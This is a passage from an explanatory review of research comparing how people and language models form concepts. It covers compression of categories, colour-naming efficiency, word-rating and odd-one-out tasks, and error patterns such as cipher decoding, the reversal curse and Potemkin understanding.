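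K-means is designed to keep distortion small. In the example, it would normally find the two natural clusters, which score 2.25. If people instead group the item at 10 with those at 0, 1 and 2, and the item at 3 with the other three, their categories score 16.69, and people seem to compress badly.

But those positions come from the model, and in people's minds the items at 3 and 10 might be swapped. If we measured distances between people's positions instead, the human categories would score 2.25 and the model's clusters 16.69. People and the model would then be equally efficient by their own distances, and each would look inefficient by the other's.

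Shani and colleagues computed all the scores from the models' embeddings, and they compared human categories with clusters that k-means had fitted to those same embeddings. The human categories would therefore tend to score worse, however well they suited the human mind. They could score better if k-means got stuck on a poor solution, or if their sizes were so uneven that they saved many bits. In the example, a group of seven and a group of one would carry 0.54 bits instead of 1, a small saving compared with the differences in distortion.

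On the same test, Llama's clusters would probably score worse in BERT's embeddings than BERT's own clusters do, and BERT's clusters would probably score worse in Llama's embeddings than Llama's own. These scores would not show that either model compresses badly.

The scores do show that human categories don't follow the natural clusters in these models' embeddings, but agreement of about 0.55 had already shown that. To find out whether people compress less efficiently, researchers would also need to score both groupings in a space built from human judgements of similarity. The classic data aren't enough to build one because they contain category membership and typicality ratings, but not how similar people consider pairs of items, such as a robin and a hammer.

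Shani and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their metrics are one of many ways to study human concepts and don't capture everything about them. Their explanation that looser categories help people reason flexibly comes from earlier psychological research. It may well be true, but this experiment doesn't test it.

### Compression and test results

If models lose understanding by forming compact categories, those with lower scores on L might do worse in other ways. Shani and colleagues compared L for 13 instruction-tuned models with their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and reported no correlation. The main text gives r = −0.20 and ρ = 0.51, which is puzzling because ρ usually stands for a rank correlation, and 0.51 would be a fairly strong one in the opposite direction from r.

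The appendix instead gives r = −0.202 and p = 0.508, so the 0.51 is a mislabeled p-value. Recalculating from the 13 pairs of scores in the appendix confirms this, giving an ordinary correlation of −0.20 with a p-value of 0.51. The rank correlation is about −0.09.

With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.7 and 0.4. Lower values of L are better, so a correlation of −0.7 would mean that models with more efficient categories do much better on the test. The result therefore doesn't show that compression is unrelated to ability.

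Conklin and colleagues, in *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression*, report that how close a model comes to optimal compression does predict its benchmark results. They measured whether a model's internal states keep only the information that helps predict the text that follows, and found that pretraining brings models close to the theoretical limit for this task. Both studies may be right because they measured different things, and a model could compress well for prediction without having compact categories of birds and furniture.

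### Colour words and the information bottleneck

Conklin and colleagues took their limit from the information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby and two colleagues introduced in 1999. It is a form of rate-distortion theory in which the error is a loss of information about something relevant, which for Conklin's models was the text that follows. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018), which Tishby co-wrote, applied the method to colour words.

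In their account, a speaker has a colour in mind and chooses a word, from which a listener tries to work out the colour. An efficient vocabulary minimises

I(M;W) − β × I(W;U)

where M is the speaker's meaning, W the word and U the colour itself. I(M;W) is the complexity of the vocabulary, roughly the number of bits needed to turn meanings into words. I(W;U) is its accuracy, or how much the word reveals about the colour.

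Suppose there are four shades, and the speaker equally often means "one of the first two" or "one of the last two". With a single word for everything, complexity, accuracy and the total are all 0. With two words, the speaker uses 1 bit and removes 1 bit of the listener's uncertainty, so the total is 1 − β. The second word is worth having only if β is above 1, when a bit of accuracy counts for more than a bit of complexity.

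Zaslavsky and colleagues took most of their data from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips, and added data for English. They placed the chips in CIELAB, a standard model of human colour perception in which the distance between nearby colours reflects how different they look. They represented each meaning as a slightly blurred region around a chip, to allow for uncertainty in perception. They could then calculate the greatest accuracy possible at each level of complexity and see how close real languages came to it.

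All the languages came close. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, a shorter workshop paper by Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), gives an average shortfall of 0.18, compared with 0.70 for an earlier theory that measured complexity by the number of common colour terms. In most languages, β was slightly above 1, where extra complexity still brings a large gain in accuracy.

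That result would mean little if almost any sensible vocabulary came close to the limit, so the researchers compared each language with 39 variants of itself. They made the variants by shifting the language's whole system of names around the colour circle, which moved the boundaries between names. Ninety-three per cent of the real languages did better than all of their variants.

The most efficient vocabularies also had soft boundaries, with some colours between two categories getting either name. Soft boundaries like those McCloskey and Glucksberg found are therefore not in themselves a sign of inefficiency.

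The calculation also requires an estimate of how often people need to talk about each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues derived this estimate from the naming data, which could bias the result in favour of the real languages. However, languages they had left out of the estimate also came close to the limit.

Colours are simpler than the furniture and fruit in Rosch's lists, but the method has also worked for objects. Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019) applied it to 192 household containers, such as bottles and boxes, in *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*. Dutch and French speakers had named pictures of the containers, and 65 Dutch speakers had sorted the pictures into piles, which the researchers used to estimate how similar people consider the containers. The Dutch and French vocabularies both did better than all 10,000 versions the researchers made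 by shuffling the containers.

This is much closer to what Shani and colleagues studied, and measured by human distances, human categories were efficient. But this measure favours human categories, since people may put two containers in the same pile partly because they call them by the same name. The researchers acknowledge that their similarity space needs further validation. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) also criticises earlier applications of the method outside colour for often relying on ad hoc choices. The evidence for colour is stronger, because CIELAB doesn't come from asking people to sort or name colours.

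### Colour words that models learn

Researchers can also score a model's colour words using how far apart people perceive colours to be. In *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) first had 39 models name the 330 chips using English colour terms. Text-only models received each colour as red, green and blue values, while models that accept images could also receive a coloured square.

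Gemini 2.0 and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 named colours almost as English speakers do. Many other models used simpler naming systems, and even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 did poorly. In Olmo 2 32B, agreement with English rose only slightly during pretraining and improved most during instruction tuning. Showing the larger models actual colours instead of numbers didn't help. All the models did badly with CIELAB coordinates, even though these reflect human colour perception better than red, green and blue values do.

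A model could name colours well just by reproducing patterns in English text. To look for the model's own tendencies, Imel and Zaslavsky repeated a 2013 experiment on iterated learning, in which people pass an artificial language from one to the next. The first participant learns made-up words for a random division of the colours, then names all 330 colour chips. The next learns from a sample of those answers, and so on for thirteen generations, so small preferences accumulate. The random divisions became orderly and came to resemble the colour categories of real languages.

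In the version for models, each generation was a prompt containing a sample of the answers from the previous one. The prompt described the items only as having features and didn't mention colours. In all four models tested, the random vocabularies became efficient within about four generations.

Gemini's vocabularies also covered the range of complexity found in human languages. An earlier version of the paper, *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias*, identifies the model as Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B ended up with simple vocabularies, at the lower end of the human range. Imel and Zaslavsky suspect these models had trouble using many examples at once. In the hardest condition, the prompt contained 84 examples of 14 made-up words. Shifting the final vocabularies around the colour circle made Gemini's significantly less efficient,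 but the results for the other three models were less clear.

The researchers conclude that the models have a human-like learning bias towards efficiency and don't just imitate their training data, but one of their own results raises doubt about this. When they repeated the procedure with circles that differed in size and in the angle of a line inside them, Gemini struggled if it received the circles as pairs of numbers and formed orderly categories only if it received images. The researchers point out that colours often appear as numbers online, while there is probably no comparable text about such circles. Gemini may therefore have recognised the colour values and used what it had learned from human writing about colour, although the words were new.

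*Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier) reports similar evidence from other neural networks. Iterated learning produced efficient, human-like colour names less clearly on its own than when combined with communication. Gemini did well without any communication, possibly because it had already learned some of this naming pattern in training.

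### Efficient at keeping what?

How efficient a compression is depends on what it is supposed to keep. Zaslavsky and colleagues measured how much a word tells a listener about a colour as people perceive it, while Shani and colleagues measured how close the members of a category lie in a language model's embeddings. People can therefore appear near-optimal in the first study and inefficient in the second even if they categorise things the same way in both.

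The two groups also used different standards of comparison. Zaslavsky's group compared each language with the best possible vocabulary at the value of β that best fit that language, and then with shifted versions of the same language. Shani's group fixed β at 1 and compared human categories with clusters fitted to the model. If they had scored the models' clusters by human distances, the clusters might well have looked inefficient.

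Imel and Zaslavsky come closer to a direct comparison, because they scored models and people by the same human colour distances. Their results give some support to the claim that models compress more than people. Three of the four models ended up with vocabularies at the simple end of the human range, and Gemini's were more efficient than those of the human participants in the 2013 experiment. The use of human colour distances can't easily explain Gemini's higher efficiency, since those distances should favour people.

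Gemini might have differed from the participants because they had to remember which made-up word went with which colours, while Gemini had all the examples in its context. The other three models' simple vocabularies may come from difficulty with long prompts. The researchers analysed the words the models chose, not the models' embeddings, so neither result shows how these models represent colours or other concepts internally.

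## Experiments that ask people and models about the same words

Researchers can examine a model's embeddings only if the company releases its internal numbers, but they can ask any chatbot the questions psychologists have long asked people. In these experiments, models rate many aspects of words much as people do. They agree less with people about bodily movement, and much less when they have to come up with a word's properties themselves.

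### Ratings, properties and odd ones out

In a rating task, people answer a question about each word with a number, such as how strongly they experience "honey" by tasting. Researchers average people's ratings for each word, ask a model the same question and correlate the model's ratings with the human averages across all the words.

In a property-listing task, participants write down what a word brings to mind. For "art", someone might list a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe. Researchers sort the answers into categories, such as perception or emotion, and compare how often each category comes up for each word.

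In an odd-one-out task, participants choose which of three objects fits least well with the others. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato, milk and a table. Tomato and milk go together because both are food, but if wine replaces the table, milk and wine go together instead. From many such choices, a program can estimate which features people use. It gives each object a list of numbers, one per dimension, and predicts the choices with the formula

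P(i and j go together) = e^s(i,j) / (e^s(i,j) + e^s(i,k) + e^s(j,k))

where k is the third object. To get the similarity s of two objects, the program multiplies their numbers on each dimension and adds up the results. Suppose there are two dimensions, food and drink, with tomato at (2, 0), milk and wine at (1, 2) and the table at (0, 0). Tomato and milk have a similarity of 2, and the table has 0 with both, so tomato and milk go together with a probability of 79 per cent. With wine instead of the table, milk and wine have a similarity of 5 and go together with a probability of 91 per cent. The program adjusts the numbers until its predictions fit the choices, and researchers then work out what each dimension means.

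### How far people agree with one another

People disagree about words too, so researchers need to know how well a second group of people would have matched the first. They can split the participants at random, correlate the averages of the two halves and use a standard formula to estimate the agreement between two full-sized groups:

r(full) = 2 × r(half) / (1 + r(half))

If ratings from two halves of a group of people correlate at 0.83, ratings from two full-sized groups would correlate at about 0.91. This agreement between people is the usual ceiling for a model's correlation with them. A model's correlation of 0.6 may therefore be excellent on a question that divides people and poor on one where they nearly all agree.

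Individual people's ratings agree with one another less than group averages do. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.5 because each adds personal quirks to a shared opinion, a perfect estimate of the shared opinion would correlate at √0.5, or 0.71, with each of them. So a model that predicts the average well can agree with a person better than another person does. In the odd-one-out task, the estimated limit for any model is about 68 per cent of people's choices predicted correctly, and guessing gets 33 per cent.

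### The senses and the body

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro with people on about 4,442 English words. The human ratings came from two published collections and cover 18 features: seven that don't refer directly to the senses (such as how good or concrete something is), six that concern the senses, and five that concern actions with parts of the body (such as the foot or torso).

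GPT-4's correlation with people's average ratings was 0.93 for both goodness and concreteness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand and arm. It was only 0.64 for how exciting a word is, but people also disagree about that, and all four models' excitement ratings matched individual people's ratings better than those people's ratings matched one another.

Xu and colleagues then counted the comparisons in which they found no credible evidence that a model agreed with individuals less than other people did. There were 16 out of 28 for the non-sensory features, 4 out of 24 for the senses and 2 out of 20 for movement. All six of the sensory and movement cases came from GPT-4. The small samples can't explain the lower counts for the senses and movement, because having far fewer pairs of people to compare should have made it harder to detect that a model fell short.

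The order of the three groups was less clear when the researchers compared the distances between words, using all the features in a group at once. OpenAI's models did only slightly worse on sensory features than on non-sensory ones, and much worse on movement features. Google's models did much worse on both sensory and movement features, with no significant difference between those two groups.

Xu and colleagues mention two possible explanations, that people rarely write about how they move and that concepts of movement depend on having a body. Their results don't show which is right. They also cite research showing that people born blind have much the same colour concepts as sighted people, so language can supply at least some sensory knowledge.

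The models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers changed the question from how much "you" experience something to how much "human beings" do. The models were therefore predicting what people report. Full agreement between the models' answers and people's would show knowledge of human experience, which a model could have without any experience of its own.

Newer models match people more closely on the senses. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 features. On the five sensory features, the ratings from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had average correlations with people's ratings of 0.84 to 0.88. On the single movement feature, the correlations ranged from 0.12 for Gemini to 0.58 for Claude. The words and questions differ from those of Xu and colleagues, but the results suggest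 that the weakness on movement has lasted longer than the weakness on the senses.

Sonnet had the best average over all 14 features, at 0.76. The main text of *The Grounding Gap* gives the human ceiling as about 0.89, while the appendix gives 0.78, based on the agreement between two groups of people. The two figures may measure different things. If two groups correlate at 0.78, a perfect estimate of their shared opinion would correlate with either group at √0.78, or about 0.88, which is 0.12 above Sonnet's average.

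### Does training on images help?

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained only on text. Xu and colleagues compared the two models from each company and found that the newer one had improved most on features that correlate with vision in people's ratings, such as how easily something can be imagined. The strength of a feature's relationship to vision accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between OpenAI's models and 26 per cent between Google's. But the models in each pair differ in many ways besides training on images, and the companies publish too little about the training to separate the causes.

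Other comparisons give less evidence that training on images makes models agree more with people. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave 77 open models a version of the odd-one-out task in which they chose which of two objects was more like a third. Models trained on images agreed with people no better than the rest. After the researchers allowed for other differences between the models, those trained on images agreed slightly less, though the sample contained few of them.

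The Qwen3 models in *The Grounding Gap* allow a closer comparison, because some sizes come in both a text-only version and one that also takes images. On the sensory features, the 8-billion-parameter text-only model correlated with people at 0.81, and the version that takes images at 0.30. At 4 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.19. The versions also differ in other parts of their training, so the images may not have caused the lower scores. But the results are evidence against the claim that adding images reliably makes a model's concepts more human-like, even concepts of what things look or feel like.

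### What comes to mind for abstract words

A rating question specifies which feature the model should consider. To find out which properties models list without that guidance, Chlapanis and colleagues gave them two experiments in which people had listed properties of abstract words, such as "justice" and "theory". Another language model sorted the properties into categories, which for the first set of words were perception and movement, emotion and other internal states, social life, and verbal association. The researchers then correlated the share of the models' properties in each category with the share of people's, word by word.

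The table gives results for some of the models, along with their averages on the rating task.

| | Listing, 293 abstract nouns | Listing, 236 abstract words | Rating, 751 nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of people | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
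| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.71 |

The best result on the 236 words is 0.36 in the detailed results and about 0.33 in the main text, both far below the 0.91 between groups of people. Larger models generally gave better ratings but were not reliably better at listing. On the 293 nouns, the models listed more verbal associations and fewer emotions and internal states than people did. They also resembled one another more than they resembled people, even though they came from different companies.

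The sorting probably didn't cause the gap, because the correlations changed by only 0.014 on average when the researchers sorted three models' answers by hand.

Comparing the models with groups makes the gap look larger than comparing them with individuals would. The correlation of 0.91 is between two groups of about 30 people each. The general form of the same formula gives an estimated correlation of only about 0.25 between two individuals, and about 0.48 between one person and a group. The best model's correlation of 0.36 is much closer to 0.48 than to 0.91.

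Individual quirks average out over a group of people, but a model's differences from people remain when its answers are averaged over repeated runs. Averaging 100 runs of Gemma 3 4B on the 293 nouns gave a correlation of 0.32, hardly more than the 0.31 for 10 runs.

The models' difficulty seems to extend to listing properties in general, although it is worse for abstract words. Chlapanis and colleagues argue that the gap is specific to abstract words, because the same models did better on concrete ones. But the correlations for concrete words still ranged only from 0.29 to 0.53, compared with at least 0.92 between groups of people.

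The contrast with the rating task suggests that the models have information about emotion and the senses but don't use it as people do when listing properties. The researchers also found features inside two Gemma models whose activity correlated with human ratings, mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. When they increased the activity of one related to social life, the share of social properties in the model's lists rose by 14.7 percentage points.

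### Millions of choices between objects

The strongest evidence of similarity comes from concrete objects. Du, Fu and colleagues collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from language models, some of which also accept images, using the same 1,854 objects that researchers had used with people. Their study, *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

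Du and colleagues used the choices to place the objects along 66 dimensions, which they could interpret. Objects of the same kind clustered together much as they do in human data. An earlier analysis of 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people had also produced 66 dimensions, including whether something is metallic, valuable or related to weapons. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts are "not identical" to human ones but share fundamental similarities with them.

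The dimensions made sense to people, which is more informative than a high correlation on a single question because nobody told the models which features to use. The models' choices could have depended on spelling or on how often words occur together, and the dimensions would then have made little sense to people.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used the internal states of Llama 3 70B to predict people's similarity ratings and odd-one-out choices, though accuracy on the choices was below the human ceiling.

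Models can add to the properties that people list for a concept. In *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (2025), researchers used AI to extend human property lists. They then chose sets of three concepts for which the extended lists and the purely human ones gave the most different predictions about similarity. People's choices agreed with the extended lists 86 per cent of the time. People may leave out properties that seem too obvious to mention but still use them when they compare things.

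These findings are compatible with the poor results on abstract words. People regularly write about the many properties of objects such as tomatoes and tables, and in an odd-one-out task the other two objects suggest which properties matter. A model asked about "justice" has to select from everything it associates with the word.

General ability doesn't guarantee human-like choices either. In the study by Studdiford and colleagues, several open models agreed with people better than GPT-5.4 did, despite much lower scores on standard tests. Larger models agreed better on average, but size made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for other features of the models. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests, had the strongest effect. It may make a model's concepts more human-like, or models without it may often fail to answer the question properly.

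### Training on human choices

Developers can also train models on human similarity judgements. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, started from the human choices and their 66 dimensions. For each set of three objects, they removed one dimension at a time to find the one that mattered most. In the example with tomato, milk and wine, removing "drink" lowers the probability of pairing milk with wine from 91 to 16 per cent, while removing "food" raises it to 96. "Drink" therefore counts as the main reason for the choice. A language model turned this reason into a written explanation, and the researchers used both the explanation and the choice to train models that accept images.

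They tested the trained models on 453,642 human choices left out of training. The table compares the results with those of the original models, which answered either immediately or after reasoning step by step.

| Qwen3-VL model | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8 billion parameters | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
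| 30 billion parameters | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

Training brought the models closer to people, but they remained well below the ceiling, which E and colleagues put at 68.7 per cent. The largest model gained less than one percentage point over step-by-step reasoning. Training also improved results on one general test of images and text but lowered them on another, where the largest model dropped 3.6 points.

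People in the original experiment made choices without explaining them, so the written reasons are a reconstruction. E and colleagues acknowledge that a single main dimension is a simplification of how people judge similarity. The test also probably reused training objects in new combinations, so it doesn't show whether the models would be more human-like with unfamiliar objects.

### Do a model's concepts stay the same from task to task?

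Someone who considers a turtle and a tortoise very similar will probably list similar properties for them and group them together when choosing among three animals. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested whether GPT-3 was equally consistent. They used 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. People in Belgium had listed the items' properties in Dutch, and people in the United States had rated the similarity of pairs and chosen which of two items was more like a third, both in English.

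The researchers mapped the answers from each task, placing similar items close together, and measured how much of the variation in one map was shared with another. For people, the listing and choosing maps shared 96 per cent of their variation, the listing and rating maps 84 per cent, and the choosing and rating maps 72 per cent. GPT-3's rating map accounted for less than half of the variation in its other two maps.

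GPT-3's other two tasks agreed more closely, sharing 72 per cent of the variation, the same as the least consistent pair of human tasks. Its map from property lists also accounted for 78 to 89 per cent of the variation in the human maps. The inconsistency therefore came mostly from its ratings. The human maps may also agree partly because the items were all reptiles or tools, and any sensible set of answers would separate the two.

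GPT-3's own property lists linked an item to a property in 786 cases. When the researchers asked about every possible pairing of item and property, such as whether an alligator has wheels, the model answered yes in 7,845 cases. A property list therefore leaves out most of the properties a model will confirm when asked, which is another reason not to treat the short lists in *The Grounding Gap* as a full account of a model's concepts.

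Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison across three tasks with newer models. Studdiford and colleagues, from the same laboratory, tested far more models but on only one kind of task. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) still cites the 2023 study for the claim that models' concepts vary with the task. *The Grounding Gap* found a difference between rating and listing, which suggests that the problem persists, but it used different words for the two tasks and measured models' agreement with people rather than each model's consistency across tasks.

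### Prompts and published answers

The wording of a request can matter as much as the choice of model. When the largest Qwen3-VL model answered at once, it matched 37 per cent of human choices, barely above guessing, and was the least human-like of the three sizes. When it reasoned first, it matched 55 per cent and was the most human-like. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports better agreement on sentences after the researchers revised their instructions. A low score can therefore mean that the prompt failed to bring out what the model had learned.

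A high score can also be misleading, because many of the human ratings are online and may have been in the models' training data. Xu and colleagues checked their results against other collections of ratings and mostly found similar agreement, but those collections were also public.

Memorisation can't easily explain the overall pattern, though. GPT-3.5 did much worse on taste and movement than on concreteness, even though the ratings for all three were equally public. The models of 2023 are therefore unlikely to have copied the ratings wholesale, but later models may have memorised some of them. Researchers could test this by collecting new ratings after a model's training cutoff, much as Cooper and colleagues used books from 2025 to check their test of memorised text.

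## Tests that compare the mistakes of models and people

We can often learn more about a method from its mistakes than from its right answers. Two pupils who correctly multiply seven by eight will both write 56, even if one remembers the answer and the other adds up sevens. If they got it wrong, the first might write 54, the answer to six times nine, while the second might lose count and write 49.

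*Beyond accuracy*, a study that compared image-recognition networks with people, measured how far two sets of answers agree beyond chance. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) calls this error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a model each get 90 of 100 questions right. By chance they would agree on about 82, with both right on 81 and both wrong on one. If they miss the same ten questions, they agree on all 100 and κ is 1. If none of their mistakes overlap, they agree on only 80 and κ is −0.11. Researchers can also change a detail that shouldn't affect the method for answering a question, and check whether the number of mistakes changes.

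### A cipher that depends on the message

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used this second approach on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. (Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it.) One task used rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Stay" becomes "Fgnl". Decoding it means moving each letter back 13 places, whatever the message says.

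The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words to make less likely sentences ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), then shuffled the words of those sentences to make very unlikely ones ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the original sentences and 13 per cent of the shuffled ones.

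When the correct answer was "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", GPT-4 wrote "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users". Both errors are real words or names with the right number of letters. A person who miscounted along the alphabet would more likely have produced a misspelling, such as "Copyrighu".

McCoy and colleagues explain the pattern with Bayes' rule:

P(message | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | message) × P(message)

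The first factor on the right is how well a message fits the letters, and the second is how likely the message is as ordinary text. The second factor makes no difference to a perfect decoder, because only one message fits the letters. For a network that has learned the cipher imperfectly, several messages remain possible. If the right message fits the letters four times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is ten times as likely as text, the wrong one comes out 2.5 times as likely overall. The researchers claim only that training should make the model behave as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does it. The same tendency to favour likely text may contribute to false claims.

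Both models also did better on common tasks than on rare ones. Rot-13 is about 60 times as common online as rot-2, which moves letters two places, and both models decoded rot-13 much better. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When it had to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

People also rely on what is likely, for example when they read bad handwriting. McCoy and colleagues assume that a person who can decode one rot-13 message can decode any other. That seems fair for someone working carefully with a pencil, but less so for someone in a hurry.

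Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, make fewer of these mistakes. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely. It also tended to write more tokens before giving an unlikely answer. It did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones, but the gap grew when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

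The bias may enter while the model writes its intermediate steps. McCoy and colleagues report that *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) had already found such an effect in other models.

When given a more detailed prompt in *CipherBank* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 88 per cent on rot-13 and the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 scored 42 per cent. But R1 scored below 1 per cent on the Vigenère cipher, where the shift changes from letter to letter. Models also did better on text with a recognisable structure, which suggests they were still partly guessing from what messages usually look like. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and a later model that can run a short program could avoid the problem altogether.

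### Counting letters

Early chatbots were notorious for miscounting the letters in a word. A person who reads "strawberry" sees every "r", but a model receives index numbers for one or more tokens, which don't show the letters. It has to learn each token's spelling from other text, so counting the letters is a little like counting those in a name you have only heard.

However, models learn a lot about spelling. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token, and both spelled over 99 per cent correctly. GPT-4 could spell the words but often failed to use their letters when it had to answer immediately. In one example, it correctly counted 30 letters, but also answered 30 when there were 29. The number 30 is much more common in text than 29, so the model's tendency to give likely answers probably contributed to the mistake.

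A model can avoid the problem by spelling the word out first, which usually gives each letter its own token. This may be why o1-preview could form acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9 per cent accuracy. Reasoning didn't always help, though. In *CipherBank*, R1 restored 47 per cent of reversed messages, compared with 66 per cent for V3.

By 2026, some models did better than people on puzzles that involve counting characters. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used grids of character strings with hidden rules, such as an even number of vowels. GPT-5 chose the right string from eight options 54 per cent of the time, while nine people averaged 43 per cent. When the task was to write the string instead, GPT-5 scored 60.5 per cent and people scored 44 per cent. Tokenization still obscures letters from a model, but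 a letter-counting mistake is no longer a reliable sign that a model wrote the answer.

### Facts that a model recalls in only one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". They trained models on facts about invented celebrities, so that earlier training could not help. One training sentence, quoted in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), was "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." After such training, a model may describe Barrington when given her name but be unable to name the film's director.

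*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the reversal curse partly to the training objective. When the name always comes first, training raises the probability of the description after the name but doesn't directly raise the probability of the name after the description. Bayes' rule links the two probabilities, but the objective doesn't enforce that link for a sentence that appears in the training data in only one order.

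The problem affects facts stored in a model's parameters. If the sentence about Barrington is in the context, the model can usually answer questions about it in either direction. People also find some things harder in reverse, such as reciting the alphabet, but a person who remembers reading that Barrington directed the film can normally say who directed it.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order. They trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases in their normal order. These models did far better on reversed questions than standard models trained with the same amount of computation. In April 2026, *The Illusion of Latent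 Generalization* examined the problem in connection with training in both directions. Users of commercial models may rarely notice it, since famous facts appear in both orders and many chatbots can search the web.

### Correct definitions and failed applications

In one test, GPT-4o clearly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this kind of failure after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend.

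Their argument is about exams. A teacher can test a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. A pupil who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question is enough to expose the mistake. Let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept, and F the set of all interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions S is what Mancoridis and colleagues call a keystone if, for every f in F,

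f = f* on S implies f = f* everywhere

If a model's interpretation is outside F, it could answer every question in S correctly and still make mistakes elsewhere that no examiner planned for. People expect a speaker who gives a good definition to be able to use it, but a model that gives one may not be able to.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined 94.2 per cent of the concepts correctly. For those concepts, they got about 28 per cent of answers wrong when judging whether something was an example, and 40 per cent wrong when producing or editing an example.

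According to the paper, the researchers doubled the rate only for tasks where guessing would be right half the time, which gives 0.55 for judging examples. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that doubling makes the figures look worse. The post halves all three rates, which gives 20 per cent for producing and editing. But the paper's standard errors confirm that the researchers didn't double those two rates. Each model produced about 30 examples that counted, so an error rate of 0.40 should have a standard error of about 0.09, which is what most models have. If the 0.40 were a doubled 0.20, the standard error would be about 0.15.

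The post's stronger objection is that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks. They only show examples of mistakes that they believe no person who understood the concept would make. Some of the models' mistakes may also be matters of opinion, since the psychology examples included 40 Reddit posts that hired experts labelled. The test therefore shows that these models often failed to apply what they could define, but not how much more often than people.

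The researchers also asked models to produce examples and later judge them, a test that doesn't require an outside expert. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its examples in 32 per cent of cases, compared with about 2 per cent for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. In another test, models wrote new questions, answered them and graded the answers. Reasoning didn't clearly help in this test, and R1's grades were wrong or inconsistent with its answers more often than those of DeepSeek-V3. In one case, a Claude model correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then rejected its own answer. These models are more than a year old, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

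### Tests from neuropsychology

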